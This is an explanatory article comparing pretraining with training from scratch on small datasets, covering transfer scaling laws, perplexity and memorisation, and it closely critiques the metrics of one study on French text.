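# Pretraining or training from scratch on small datasets: memorisation, bias and the limits of transfer

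## Pretraining, fine-tuning and training from scratch

A neural network can be trained on a small dataset, such as a few megabytes of text or a few thousand labelled images, in two ways. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so the network learns everything from the small dataset. The alternative is to start with a network already trained on a much larger and more general dataset. That earlier training is called pretraining, and the further training on the small dataset is called fine-tuning. In both cases, the small dataset is called the target dataset because its task is the one of interest.

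The usual advice is to start with a pretrained network. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls this approach "common and highly effective" for small image datasets. But some researchers have got better results by training from scratch on small datasets, and even where pretraining helps, researchers disagree about what it contributes.

### What training changes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo or codes that stand for pieces of words. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces the output, such as the probability that the photo shows a cat. The numbers that the layers multiply by are called weights. The weights and some added constants make up the network's parameters. The architecture is the number of layers and how they connect. Training normally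 changes the weights but not the architecture, so what the network learns is stored in the weights.

Before training, the weights hold small random values (random initialisation), and the output is meaningless. *Deep Learning with Python* describes training as a loop of four steps: taking a batch of examples with their correct answers, running the network on them, computing the loss (a number for how far the outputs are from the answers), and changing all the weights slightly so that the loss on that batch falls. The loop then repeats with another batch. The book illustrates the fourth step with a single weight of 0.3 and a loss of 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 raises the loss to 0.6, and lowering it to 0.25 lowers the loss to 0.4, so the weight should go down. Testing every weight this way would be impractical in a network with millions of them. Gradient descent, the standard method, uses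 calculus to find the right direction for all of them at once.

Nothing in this loop requires the starting values to be random, which is why pretraining is possible at all.

In pretraining on text, a network guesses the next token (a word or part of a word), and each correction adjusts its weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare this to a game devised by the computer scientist Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it and the dataset can be enormous. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens. Four megabytes of English text is roughly a million tokens, or about one fifteen-millionth of that amount.

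For images, the pretraining task is often classification. ImageNet, a common dataset for this, has 1.4 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. In a network trained this way, the layers near the input learn to detect edges, colours and textures, and later layers detect more specific things like a cat's ear. Edges and textures appear in nearly every kind of picture, which is the main reason to expect the weights to be useful for a task with quite different classes.

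Fine-tuning then continues the loop on the target dataset. A language model can simply continue the same next-token training, as if the new text came at the end of the pretraining data, as Jurafsky and Martin describe in the chapter *Large Language Models*. An image classifier needs more care because its final layers were trained for the old classes, and the new task needs new ones, which start out random. Early in training, these random layers would cause large weight updates throughout the network and destroy what it learned in pretraining. The practitioner therefore first freezes the pretrained layers, so that their weights can't change, and trains only the new ones. Fine-tuning proper begins when the practitioner unfreezes some or all of the pretrained layers and trains them together with the new ones.

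*Deep Learning with Python* works through an example with 2,000 training photos of cats and dogs. A small network trained from scratch classifies 78.6% of new photos correctly. Randomly flipping, rotating and zooming the training photos, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, raise this to 83.9%. A network pretrained on ImageNet reaches 98.1% with its pretrained layers frozen, and 98.5% after fine-tuning.

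The book calls this "a bit of an unfair comparison" because ImageNet already contains many cats and dogs. The two networks also differ in size. The pretrained one has 41 layers of weights and the small one has six, so the gap of 14 or 15 percentage points reflects both the starting weights and the architecture. Isolating the effect of the starting weights requires two models that differ only in those weights, each properly tuned. The pretraining gain is then the score of the fine-tuned model minus the score of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same data.

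### Training, validation and held-out data

A model's score on its training data is a poor guide to how it will do on other data, so practitioners split their data into three sets. The training loop uses the training set to change the weights. Practitioners don't train the model on the validation set, but they constantly check its score on that set to decide, for example, how many layers to use and when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end. Held-out data, in the strict sense, are examples used only to test the model.

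A test set is needed as well as a validation set because choosing settings is a kind of learning. *Deep Learning with Python* describes this as a leak, because each time someone changes a setting based on the validation score, a little information about the validation set gets into the model. After many rounds, the model does artificially well on the validation set.

Small datasets make all of this harder, since every example in the test set is one fewer to learn from. Chance also affects the test score more. If a model's true accuracy is 84%, its score on 2,000 test photos will typically be off by about 0.8 percentage points, and on 100 photos by nearly 4. The book suggests reshuffling the data, splitting it again and checking whether the score changes a lot. If it does, one remedy is K-fold validation, which involves cutting the data into K equal parts, training K models that each leave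 out a different part, and averaging their scores on the parts they left out.

### Loss and perplexity

For language models the loss has a precise meaning. At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Take the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, and compute −ln *p*. This is the surprise at that token, in units called nats. A token that the model was certain of has a surprise of 0, and a token with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6. The loss is the average over all *N* tokens of the text:

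loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 2.93 nats is a perplexity of *e*^2.93, or about 18.7, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 18.7 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1.0 means perfect prediction. A small change in loss produces a larger change in perplexity, so a fall in loss from 2.93 to 2.83 lowers perplexity from 18.7 to 16.9.

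Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* uses a toy language small enough to check the arithmetic by hand. Its three words are red, green and blue, and the test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3. Another model, which gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, has a loss of 0.64 nats on the same text and a perplexity of 1.89. Its perplexity is lower because it gives a high probability to red, the most frequent word in the text, although the one blue adds heavily to the loss.

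Perplexity is a per-token average, so it is not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. This matters when comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch, because the pretrained model normally comes with its own tokeniser and whoever trains from scratch may well choose another.

Neither number means much unless the reader knows which text it was measured on. A perplexity near 1.0 would be astonishing on held-out text, but on the training text it may only mean that the model has memorised that text.

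### Memorisation, overfitting and capacity

A model memorises training examples when it stores them so that it can reproduce them, whether or not it also learns anything general. It overfits when it gets better on the training data while getting worse on held-out data. The two often occur together, but a model could memorise a phone number from its training text and still predict new text just as well as before.

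Capacity is how much information a model's parameters can store. *Deep Learning with Python* shows that ordinary networks have plenty of it. Its example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the labels shuffled, so that a picture of a 4 may carry the label 7. The labels then have no relation to the pictures, but the training loss still falls because the network memorises which label goes with each picture. Its accuracy on new pictures stays at 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

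Networks trained on real labels usually learn something general while fitting the training data. In the cat and dog example, the network trained from scratch on the plain photos approached 100% accuracy on its training photos, while its validation accuracy peaked at around 80%. Its validation loss was lowest after only 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The usual response is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where the validation score was best.

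### How small is small?

Whether a dataset is small depends partly on the model, so there is no fixed number of examples that separates small datasets from large ones. *Deep Learning with Python* compares three networks trained on the same MNIST digits. A network with a single layer never clearly overfits. One with two intermediate layers of 128 units each starts to overfit after eight epochs. One with three intermediate layers of 2,048 units each overfits almost at once, so the digits are a small dataset for this network even though they are a large one for the single-layer network.

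A model trained on a small amount of text can also memorise it. *N-gram Language Models* counts 884,647 words in Shakespeare's works, 29,066 of them distinct, so a model that only counts how often each word occurs has an average of about 30 occurrences per word. A model that predicts each word from the three before it has far less data for each sequence, because there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ possible four-word sequences and the works contain almost none of them. After "It cannot be", such a model has only six words to choose from, and the sentence it generates in the chapter's example appears word for word in *King John*.

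Whether a dataset is too small also depends on the task and the model. *Deep Learning with Python* defines "few" images as anywhere from a few hundred to a few tens of thousands. A few hundred can be enough if the task is simple and the model is small and well protected against overfitting, but a few tens are not enough to train an image network to solve a complex problem. A report that pretraining did better or worse than training from scratch "on small data" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the model and the difficulty of the task.

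### Three meanings of "bias"

Machine-learning papers use the word "bias" in several ways, and arguments about pretraining run into at least three of them.

In statistics, bias is an error that pushes an estimate in the same direction every time. *N-gram Language Models* uses the word in this sense when it explains that a separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of how well a model generalises. If test sentences slip into the training data, the model gives them too high a probability and scores better than it should. This is a concern for pretrained models because a dataset scraped from the web may well include the test set.

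Bias can also mean a built-in preference for some solutions over others, usually called inductive bias, and it is often useful. Many different settings of the weights will fit a small dataset, and the architecture partly determines which one training reaches. A convolutional network, the type in the cat and dog example, detects the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately that a cat on the left and a cat on the right are both cats. Pretrained weights can also create a preference, because training moves in small steps from its starting point and a short run on a small dataset may not move very far.

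Bias can also mean skew inherited from earlier data, which is closest to the word's everyday meaning. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model trained repeatedly on sentences like "The professor said that he", which learns to associate professors only with men. They also point out that people in the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of the training text, which skews model output towards their topics and perspectives. Fine-tuning on a small dataset that never mentions professors does nothing directly to remove the association between professors and men.

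(The added constants in a network's layers are also called biases. That is just a name, and it has no bearing on any of this.)

### Four views

Researchers who have compared pretraining with training from scratch hold roughly four views. Some hold that pretraining matters most when data are scarce, because the large dataset supplies what the small one lacks. Others report that training from scratch works better on small datasets, and one explanation they offer is that the network can memorise them. A third view is that pretraining mainly saves training time, and that a network trained from scratch performs about as well if it trains for long enough. Finally, some argue that pretraining leaves a bias from the earlier data that fine-tuning does not remove.

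## The view that pretraining matters most when data are scarce

The usual advice to pretrain when data are scarce assumes that pretraining helps in two ways. It steers training towards weights that already work on related data, out of the many that fit a small dataset, and it supplies information that the small dataset lacks. A large target dataset would do much of this by itself, so pretraining should matter most when the target dataset is small.

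### Pretraining one layer at a time

The evidence for steering comes from an older kind of pretraining. Until 2006, researchers found it hard to train networks with many layers from random weights. They then discovered that training worked much better if they first pretrained each layer separately, without labels. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues ran a long series of experiments to find out why, reported in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010).

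In one version of the method, the researcher sets some pixels of each image to zero at random and trains the first layer so that the original image can be reconstructed from its output. The researcher then freezes that layer, trains the second in the same way on the first layer's output, and repeats this for each later layer. After that, the researcher adds an output layer for the classes and trains the whole network on labelled examples. The unlabelled images came from the target dataset itself, so extra images can't explain the benefit.

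On the MNIST digits, pretraining lowered the average test error from 1.81% to 1.41% in networks with one intermediate layer, and from 1.77% to 1.37% in networks with two. Without pretraining, the error rose beyond two intermediate layers and networks with five failed to train, whereas with pretraining the error kept falling up to four. Erhan and colleagues repeated the comparison from as many as 400 random starting points, so a few lucky runs can't account for the difference.

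Pretraining leaves the weights larger than random initialisation does, and that alone might have helped. To test this, Erhan and colleagues drew new random weights with the same spread of values as the pretrained ones. The error was 1.94% with one layer and 1.69% with two. Most of the benefit of pretraining had gone, so the relationships between the weights mattered more than their size.

Another possibility was that pretraining helped gradient descent reach a lower training loss. In networks with one intermediate layer, it did. In deeper networks, pretraining led to a higher training loss but a lower test loss, as a regulariser does. A regulariser restricts a network during training so that it overfits less, for example by penalising large weights. Pretraining restricts a network because gradient descent tends to stay in the region of weights where it starts. A penalty on large weights did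 not help nearly as much.

Because pretraining restricts a network, it should harm one that has little capacity to spare. Erhan and colleagues varied the width of the layers from 25 to 800 units and found that pretraining helped wide networks at every depth but raised the test error of small, shallow ones. They suggest that a small layer only has room for the most prominent variations among the images, which may not be the ones that distinguish the digits. These results support the usual advice only for networks large enough to overfit.

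Erhan and colleagues also found that pretrained networks were still ahead after about 10 million examples from a generator that supplied a practically endless stream of distorted digits. Scarcity doesn't explain this lead. They think the earliest examples determine which region of weight space a network ends up in, so the benefit of a good start lasts.

### Measuring the benefit in units of data

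Someone with a small dataset wants to know how much data pretraining saves, which an error rate does not show. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this for language models at OpenAI. They trained transformers, the architecture of most language models, to predict Python code. Some started from random weights. Others had already trained on English text from the web, Wikipedia and books, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The researchers varied model size and the amount of Python each by a factor of about 10,000, and used early stopping throughout.

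"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measures the benefit of pretraining by comparing two models of the same size, one pretrained and one trained from scratch. If the pretrained model reaches a certain loss on held-out Python after fine-tuning on 1 million characters, and the other model needs 100 million characters to reach the same loss, then the effective data transferred is 99 million characters. In symbols, D_T = D_E − D_F, where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_E is the amount of data the model trained from scratch needs, and D_F is the size of the target dataset used for fine-tuning.

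When data were scarce, a simple formula described the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. For pretraining on text, k is 1.9 × 10⁴, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. This is a power law, so multiplying D_F by some factor multiplies D_T by that factor raised to the power 0.18.

Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of a given size needs to come within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. They counted data as scarce when a model had at most a tenth of that amount, and they fitted the formula only to datasets in this range. With more Python, the fit broke down, and some small pretrained models did worse than the same models trained from scratch, an effect they named ossification.

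Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from English. They had considered another explanation, that the pretrained models might have seen the target material before, because web text contains some Python. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so they added that much Python to the pretraining data. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold.

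### A worked example

Take a model with 40 million parameters and a target dataset of 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. The formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ characters

Pretraining on text is therefore equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or about 470 times the target dataset. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their measured curve for the same case. The formula has to fit many model and dataset sizes at once, so it can easily miss a single point by a factor of two, and the multiple is only a rough figure.

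The table applies the formula to the same model with larger datasets, and with the coefficients for pretraining on text and other code (k = 2.1 × 10⁵, α = 0.096 and β = 0.38).

| Target dataset (characters) | D_T, text only | Multiple of target dataset | D_T, text and other code | Multiple of target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 140 million | 470 | 550 million | 1,800 |
| 3 million | 220 million | 72 | 680 million | 230 |
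| 30 million | 330 million | 11 | 850 million | 28 |

When the target dataset grows a hundredfold, the multiple for text falls from 470 to 11, which fits the usual advice. But D_T itself more than doubles, so pretraining replaces more Python in absolute terms when the dataset is larger, even though the benefit is greatest for small datasets in proportion to their size.

A large multiple does not guarantee a good model either, since 140 million characters is less than 1% of the 22 billion in the full Python collection. English is also a poor substitute for Python. The pretraining text had 24 billion characters, so roughly 170 characters of English were equivalent to one character of Python. Pretraining still helps because general text is so plentiful.

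### Why a larger model can stand in for more data

The exponent for model size is about twice the exponent for data. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and using a hundred times as much target data multiplies it by 100^0.18, or 2.3. In the example, a model with 400 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python has a D_T of 340 million characters. The original model reaches nearly the same D_T, 330 million, with 30 million characters of Python.

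Equal values of D_T mean roughly equal losses here because, when data are scarce, the amount of data limits the loss much more than model size does. Ten times more parameters therefore lower the loss about as much as a hundred times more Python. This makes downloading a larger pretrained model a very good option for someone who can't collect more data.

Hernandez and colleagues trained increasingly large models on the same small Python dataset. Making the models larger soon stopped helping those trained from scratch, but it continued to help the pretrained ones. Their formula describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. A plausible reason is that a larger model learns more from the pretraining text and so has more to transfer.

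Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, with almost no Python to train on. They estimated that pretraining on text would then be worth about 370 million characters of Python. They call this estimate speculative because the model is two orders of magnitude larger than their largest, and the dataset is five orders of magnitude smaller than their smallest.

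### How much tuning could change the numbers

Hernandez and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work on natural language and did little tuning for code, fine-tuning or small datasets. The warm-up suited the small datasets particularly badly. During warm-up, a common precaution, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rose gradually over the first 3,000 updates. Each update used 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens, but the smallest dataset had only 100,000. Completing the warm-up would have meant going through that dataset more than 15,000 times, and the runs on small datasets ended long before then. Pretrained models and models trained from scratch used the same schedule, but weights that start out random have to change more, so the schedule may have held back the models trained from scratch more and inflated the benefit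 of pretraining.

Later work estimates how much a model trained from scratch can gain from better settings. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on only 200 million tokens of web text, and the usual settings led to overfitting. The best weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero, was up to 30 times the usual value. They estimate that models with this setting could match the standard recipe trained on 2.29 times as much data. Combining the predictions of several models raised the estimate to 5.17 times. Both estimates assume unlimited model size, and the best results they obtained were 2.09 and 3.75 times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds another regularisation method, with a further gain equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much data.

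Gains of 2.29 to 5.17 times would cut a multiple of 470 to roughly 90 to 200, which is still large, but would cut a multiple of 11 to less than 5. The gains might be larger on very small datasets, where models have far more room to overfit. The largest models in Kim and colleagues' experiments had seven parameters for every token of training data, whereas a 40-million-parameter model trained on 100,000 tokens has 400.

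Fine-tuning also benefits from better settings. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) tested 150-million-parameter models with 4 million target tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing some general text back in during fine-tuning had the same effect as up to 1.87 times more target data. Using one continuous learning-rate schedule for pretraining and fine-tuning had the same effect as between 2.77 and 9.92 times more, although this requires control over the pretraining run. Hernandez and colleagues may therefore have underestimated both pretrained models and models trained from scratch, and it is unclear whether their multiples would rise or fall if both were trained with the best settings.

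### Tests on other kinds of data

The coefficients also come from a single target, Python. De Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024) have since applied the same measure to human languages in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*. They pretrained 65-million-parameter models on English, Russian or Chinese and fine-tuned them on 6 megabytes of another language. In Spanish, the perplexity per byte was 12.54 from scratch and 3.16 after pretraining on English, which was equivalent to 121 megabytes of Spanish. Even pretraining on Chinese, which has an entirely different script, was equivalent to 50 megabytes.

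However, the models trained from scratch were probably a weak baseline. Each update used about 524,000 bytes, so the ten passes that de Souza and colleagues allowed for fine-tuning come to only about 115 updates on 6 megabytes of data. If the models trained from scratch had no more updates than that, they had barely begun to learn.

The most direct test of the formula is *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained transformers to diagnose heart conditions from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, then compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on six other tasks. Fine-tuning needed less data on all six, which supports the general claim, but the exponents were very different from those for Python. The exponent for data ranged from 0.42 to 2.59 across the four tasks for which they report one. An exponent above 1 means that the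 multiple grows with the target dataset, contrary to the usual advice that pretraining matters most when data are scarce.

The exponent for model size was negative on every task, so pretraining saved relatively more data for smaller models. One possible reason is that pretraining used only six diagnostic labels, which may not have given larger models much more to learn. The data exponent also seems to have a different meaning here. Hernandez and colleagues took a small value as a sign that the pretraining and target data are similar, but Li and colleagues found the largest values on the tasks closest to pretraining.

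Other results agree better with the original finding on model size. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) covers 300 training runs at 12 model sizes. Enriching the pretraining data with physics beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, lowered the loss at every size and helped larger models more.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) compared 2-billion-parameter language models in eight languages. Starting from a multilingual model gave better results than training from scratch until training had covered between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The crossover came later for larger models. Those totals count every token processed, including repeats, so they are not thresholds for dataset size. Still, a dataset of a few million tokens is far below them.

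Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, objected both to the single pair of English and Python and to the absence of the amount of pretraining from the formula. Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 15 stages of its pretraining on small samples of five datasets, and fitted a different law for the loss:

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

In this formula, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of either could remove. The exponents differ from those in the earlier law. G is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that would remain after unlimited pretraining. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented biographies. By the end of the model's pretraining, the term A × p^−α had fallen to about 0.05 for the encyclopedia, so more pretraining of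 the same kind could hardly help, but more fine-tuning data could.

The gap is not a simple measure of similarity, though. It was only 0.55 for a cat genome, which is nothing like English. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for a model to learn.

For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) ranks the amount of pretraining data as the strongest influence on the final score, ahead of model size and well ahead of the amount of fine-tuning data. That fits the idea that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs. But these effects vary so much in size between fields that the Python coefficients can't safely be applied to a new dataset. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which adapts the formula to choose a mix of fine-tuning data, fits separate coefficients for each domain. Hernandez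 and colleagues suggest an inexpensive test for anyone deciding whether to collect more data, which is to fine-tune on 1% and 10% of the available data, then fine-tune models of different sizes on all of it, and compare the losses.

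## The claim that training from scratch wins on small datasets by memorising them

In *From Scratch vs Pre-trained*, Charlet (2025), who also publishes as RDTvlokip, reported that a model trained from scratch beat a pretrained one on 1 and 5 megabytes (MB) of French, and that the pretrained model won only on 10 and 20 MB. The Spanish experiment by de Souza and colleagues suggests instead that a model pretrained on English should have a large head start on a few megabytes of French. Charlet attributes the wins on the small datasets to memorisation. This explanation is odd, because memorising one text does not normally help a model predict another.

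### The experiment

Charlet took all four datasets from one 20 MB collection of French text. On each dataset, Charlet trained a transformer from random weights and also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2 on 40 GB of web text (*Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, 2026). That text was nearly all English and 2,000 times the size of the largest French dataset.

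The model trained from scratch had six layers, each 768 units wide, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a maximum input length of 512 tokens. These dimensions imply about 50 million parameters. Charlet doesn't say which size of GPT-2 the experiment used, but even the smallest has 124 million parameters, and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The two models therefore differed in size and vocabulary as well as in their starting weights.

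Charlet also adjusted two training settings to the size of the dataset, reasoning that small datasets need more protection against overfitting. Dropout, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, was 30% for the 1 and 5 MB datasets and 20% for the 10 and 20 MB datasets. The learning rate for the model trained from scratch was 0.0001 for datasets up to 5 MB and 0.0002 for larger ones, and GPT-2 had half those rates.

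The results include test loss, perplexity and two scores of Charlet's own. The overfitting score measures the gap between training and validation performance, so lower is better. The generalisation score is "a composite metric" of performance on held-out data, and higher is better. Charlet picks the winner by the generalisation score but gives no formula for either score.

| Dataset | Model | Generalisation score | Test loss | Perplexity | Overfitting score |
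|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | From scratch (winner) | 59.0 | 5.021 | 151.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 MB | GPT-2 | 57.8 | 3.298 | 27.0 | 0.38 |
| 5 MB | From scratch (winner) | 88.7 | 0.037 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 5 MB | GPT-2 | 63.6 | 2.929 | 18.7 | 0.44 |
| 10 MB | From scratch | 36.4 | 0.028 | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| 10 MB | GPT-2 (winner) | 56.7 | 2.944 | 19.0 | 0.73 |
| 20 MB | From scratch | 40.8 | 0.014 | 1.0 | 1.45 |
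| 20 MB | GPT-2 (winner) | 46.0 | 2.932 | 18.8 | 1.10 |

Charlet infers from these results a threshold somewhere between 5 and 10 MB, and so advises readers to consider training from scratch below 5 MB, try both methods between 5 and 10 MB, and expect a pretrained model to do better above 10 MB.

### Why a blank start might help

Charlet gives three reasons why a model trained from scratch might do better on a small dataset. It has no linguistic bias from earlier data, so it can adapt more readily to the patterns of the new text. It can devote all its capacity to that text. It also has no earlier knowledge that could be lost or interfere with learning, whereas a pretrained model may lose old abilities while training on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

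The argument about bias is strongest when, as here, the pretraining was in another language. Part of the bias is in the vocabulary, which fine-tuning normally doesn't change. *AG-BPE: Advanced Benchmarking and Dataset Improvements* (Charlet, 2025) gives the French word "gouvernementale" as an example. The tokeniser of BERT, another pretrained language model, has an English vocabulary and splits the word into "go", "uve", "rne", "mental" and "e", while a tokeniser built from French text splits it into "gouvernement" and "ale", a real noun and a real ending. GPT-2's vocabulary also comes from mostly English text, so a fine-tuned GPT-2 probably has to assemble many French words from similar fragments.

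The other two arguments, about capacity and forgetting, are weaker. Capacity matters only if the model has too little of it, and GPT-2 had at least twice as many parameters as the model trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues saw pretraining harm small models that had plenty of target data, which is the opposite of the situation here. Forgetting English hurts a French model only if the English was useful for French, and the model trained from scratch never had any English to use.

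According to Charlet's article, the model trained from scratch reproduced passages of its training text word for word, and its high scores on small datasets mostly reflect this copying. Charlet does not claim that the model learned better French. He warns readers to be suspicious of near-perfect scores on small datasets, recommends testing on text from outside the domain, and says that firm conclusions would need gigabytes of data. These warnings are sensible, but Charlet still accepts that the model won by the chosen measure, and the table gives reasons to doubt that.

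### The winner depends on the measure

Each of Charlet's measures gives a different pattern of winners:

| Measure | 1 MB | 5 MB | 10 MB | 20 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation score | From scratch | From scratch | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Test loss | GPT-2 | From scratch | From scratch | From scratch |
| Overfitting score | GPT-2 | From scratch | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |

The threshold appears only when models are compared by generalisation score. By test loss, the usual measure for language models, the order is reversed, and GPT-2 wins on the smallest dataset but loses on all the others.

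The result at 1 MB is especially hard to accept. GPT-2 had a much lower test loss (3.298 against 5.021) and a lower overfitting score, yet its composite generalisation score was 1.2 points worse. The table does not show what caused this.

For the model trained from scratch on 5 MB or more, the generalisation score seems to depend almost entirely on the overfitting score. Dividing 100 by one plus the overfitting score gives 89.3, 36.5 and 40.8, and the reported scores are 88.7, 36.4 and 40.8. The same calculation gives 69.0 at 1 MB, where the reported score is 59.0, so this can't be the whole formula. But the close match in the other three runs suggests that their generalisation scores hardly measured how well the model predicted the test text.

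It is also unclear what the overfitting score measures. It can't be the test loss minus the training loss. At 10 MB the score is 1.74 and the test loss is 0.028, so the training loss would have to be about −1.71, and a loss is never negative. A relative gap would work:

overfitting score = (test loss − training loss) / training loss

On this reading, the training loss at 10 MB was 0.010, and what Charlet calls severe overfitting was a difference of 0.018 nats between two losses that were both almost zero. GPT-2's score of 0.73 on the same dataset would mean a training loss of 1.70 and a difference of 1.24 nats. That difference is about 70 times as large, but it counts as less overfitting because the score divides it by the training loss, which was much higher for GPT-2. The score therefore penalises any model whose training loss is close to zero.

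Charlet may instead have measured the gap, in nats, on a validation set separate from the test set. In that case the validation loss at 10 MB was at least 1.74 while the test loss was 0.028, so the two sets can't both have been ordinary unseen French.

### Comparing losses across vocabularies

The two models' test losses per token can't be compared directly, because the models have different tokenisers. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose one tokeniser treats "chocolate" as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 8. The loss on that word is 2.08 nats. Another tokeniser splits the word into "choco" and "late", and its model gives "choco" a probability of 1 in 8 and then "late" a probability of 1. The total loss is still 2.08 nats, but the average over the two tokens is 1.04. The perplexities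 are therefore 8 and 2.8, although both models predicted the word equally well.

The remedy is to divide the total surprise by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, usually the number of bytes. A byte is the basic unit of computer storage. An unaccented letter takes up one byte, and an accented French letter takes up two. Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, also converts nats into bits:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

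In the example, both models need 3 bits for the 9 bytes of "chocolate", or 0.33 bits per byte.

The size of this effect varies a lot between tokenisers. *AG-BPE: Attention-Guided Byte-Pair Encoding for Semantic-Aware Tokenization* (2025), another article by Charlet, compares several on a text that mixes languages. The compression ratio, roughly the average length of text per token, ranges from 2.91 for GPT-2's tokeniser to 4.66 for the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Two equally good models could therefore differ by a factor of 1.6 in loss per token.

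A change of tokeniser can make losses hard to compare even within one company's figures. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the series may not correct for the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On Charlet's mixed text, that change alone would raise the loss per token by about 20%, though the effect on other text could be much smaller. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, adjusts the losses of 19 models for their tokenisers before comparing them.

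Charlet's study of French doesn't report bytes per token for either model, so any conversion is approximate. The nearest figures are in the *AG-BPE* article with the French example. There, a French tokeniser with 12,000 tokens had a compression ratio of 3.57, and GPT-2's again had 2.91. If these are close to the average bytes per token in the French collection, the test losses become:

| Dataset | From scratch, bits per byte | GPT-2, bits per byte |
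|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 2.03 | 1.64 |
| 5 MB | 0.015 | 1.45 |
| 10 MB | 0.011 | 1.46 |
| 20 MB | 0.006 | 1.45 |

At 1 MB the conversion narrows GPT-2's lead but doesn't remove it, so GPT-2 probably did predict the test text better. For a tie, the French tokeniser would need 1.52 times as many bytes per token as GPT-2's, and on the mixed text it had 1.23 times as many. The ratio on pure French could be higher, because pure French would suit the French tokeniser better, or lower, because the mixed text also contained Korean, which GPT-2's tokeniser handles very badly.

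The choice of tokeniser hardly matters for the larger datasets. At 3.9 bytes per token, the 5 MB result would be 0.014 bits per byte, and even at one byte per token it would be only 0.053.

### A perplexity of 1.0 on unseen text

A loss of 0.037 nats means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 96%. The probability of getting 100 tokens in a row right, about the length of a short paragraph, is then 2.5%. If the test text really was new to the model, the model could continue it word for word for a paragraph about once in every 40 attempts, which no writer could do with a stranger's text, even one with excellent French. The loss at 20 MB implies success about once in every four attempts.

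Compression also shows the problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's post announcing its figures, Pachocki (2026) treats predicting text and compressing it as equivalent, because a good predictor can be turned into a compressor that uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. With the 5 MB model as the predictor, 1 MB of the test text would shrink to less than 2 KB.

One of Charlet's later French models gives a more believable figure. According to its model card, *Cadence-15M-fr* is a transformer with 15 million parameters, which Charlet trained from scratch with two passes over up to 85 million tokens of French, about 15 times as much text as the 20 MB dataset. Its validation perplexity was 28.9, or a loss of 3.36 nats. If its tokens average 4 bytes, a common rule of thumb for GPT-2's tokeniser, that is about 1.2 bits per byte, and 1 MB of text would shrink to about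 150 kilobytes. The model is smaller than the one in the earlier study and the text is different, so the results are not directly comparable. But neither difference could plausibly account for a factor of 80.

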